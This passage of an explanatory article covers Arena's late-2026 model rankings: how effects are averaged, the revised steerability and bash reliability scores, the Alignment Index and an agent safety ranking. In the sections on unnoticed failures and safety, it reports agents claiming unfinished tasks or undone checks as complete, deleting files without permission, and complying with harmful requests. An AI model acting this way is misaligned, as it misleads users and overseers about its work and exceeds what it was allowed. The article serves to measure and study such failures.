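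and the first ranking averaged these effects over the five signals. Suppose three models succeed in 80%, 70% and 60% of tasks. Their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. If a fourth model succeeds in 90%, the average rises from 70% to 75%, and the first three fall by 5 points each without having changed. In August 2026, Arena (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at +12.19% and GPT 5.6 Sol at +10.86%.

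The calculation needs neither opponents nor a formula for strength, so the cycles that cause problems for the Bradley–Terry model can't arise. Random assignment also prevents users from giving their hardest tasks to their favourite model, which would make that model look worse. But it only prevents this bias across all of a model's sessions, not within the sessions where users chose to react. If people who get a bad result from one model tend to leave without clicking "disapprove", that model's confirmed success rate will be too high.

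### The new definitions of September and October 2026

Two of the original signals had a similar weakness, because they covered only sessions where something had gone wrong. Suppose one model makes ten mistakes in 100 turns and fixes eight when corrected, while another makes two and fixes one. The first model's success rate after corrections is 80% and the second's is 50%, although the second made far fewer mistakes.

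On 30 September 2026, Arena changed its steerability score to count every turn it can judge, so a model now gets credit for being right the first time. Repeated corrections still count more heavily against a model than a single one. Arena said it made the change because the newest models need fewer corrections, which the old score did not reflect.

Twelve days later it replaced bash recovery with bash reliability, which measures the share of commands that fail. Bash recovery gave no credit for a session without failures. It also counted any successful command after a failure as a recovery, even if the two were unrelated.

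Arena also changed how it detects failures. Fixed rules had counted some correct commands as errors, such as a search that found nothing, and had missed errors hidden inside a chain of commands. An AI model now assesses each command's purpose and whether the agent caused the error. Many models' scores changed as a result, although the agents had not, so the earlier scores had depended heavily on how failure was defined.

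The new measure also has a weakness: it can make an agent look more reliable only because it splits the same work into smaller steps. If two agents each make two failed commands, one in 10 attempts and the other in 40, their failure rates are 20% and 5%.

In November, Arena (2026) introduced new scales for the agent rankings. The 22 November coding ranking covers 69 models and about 1.06 million sessions, and uses four signals: task completion, praise or complaint, steerability and bash reliability. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 107 points overall but comes second for task completion, eight points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, so its overall lead depends on the other signals. Sonnet's typical task also cost $8.38, about a quarter as much as Fable's. A reader who cares mainly about finished work might well choose Sonnet.

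### Failures that users may not notice

Corrections and complaints depend on the user noticing a problem. Arena had already found in June that agents sometimes presented incomplete work as finished, which it called "bluffing". A user who believes the agent may praise it and click "approve".

Arena's Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October 2026, ranks models by how well they avoid three such failures. The Chinese news report *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026) describes them as doing something the user did not ask for, attributing a statement or fact to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished an unfinished task. The first index compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have done checks they had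 not done.

Measuring rare failures takes many sessions. If the sessions were divided evenly, each model would have about 3,300. A model that deleted files without permission in 1% of them would do so about 33 times, and its estimated rate would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. The index could distinguish it from a model that did so in 2% of sessions, but probably not from one that did so in 1.3%.

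Votes are even less suitable for measuring whether a model refuses dangerous requests, because someone who wants help with a scam will prefer the model that provides it. Arena's first safety ranking for agents, published on 3 December 2026, uses no votes. Its test set consists of 735 requests that a model should refuse, drawn from 180,000 real conversations, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). Each of 15 open-weight models received every request five times in an isolated environment, and other AI models graded its actions.

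The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. MiniMax complied with 68.3% of the requests at least once in five attempts. If every attempt had independently had a 44.2% chance of compliance, that figure would have been about 95%, so the model must refuse some kinds of request fairly consistently and accept others. An agent can also do harm before it refuses. According to the report, the model took an action before eventually refusing in 29.5% of cases.

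### Comparing the four kinds of evidence

Voting arenas and automatic evaluation increasingly overlap. The safety ranking draws on live conversations but reuses the same requests for every model, as a static benchmark does, and the bash reliability measure depends on an automatic judge. The methods still differ in cost and in what they can detect.

| | Cost | Speed for a new model | Repeatability | What it can detect |
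|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Voters are unpaid, but the site needs a large audience and two outputs per battle | Days | Low, because visitors and prompts change | Anything visitors notice and care about, including tone and taste |
| Fixed automatic metrics | Very low | Seconds or minutes once the outputs exist | Exact, with the same outputs and settings | Wrong answers, distance from a reference, lack of variety, copying |
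| Automatic judges | Moderate, since an AI model examines every output | Under an hour with AutoEval | Fairly high, though a judge can change its answer between runs | What earlier voters tended to prefer, and broken features if the judge can use the program |
| Behaviour signals | High, with some tasks costing over $30 each | As long as users take to complete many tasks | Low for live sessions, but organisers can rescore the records | Corrections, complaints, failed commands, unauthorised actions, time and expense |
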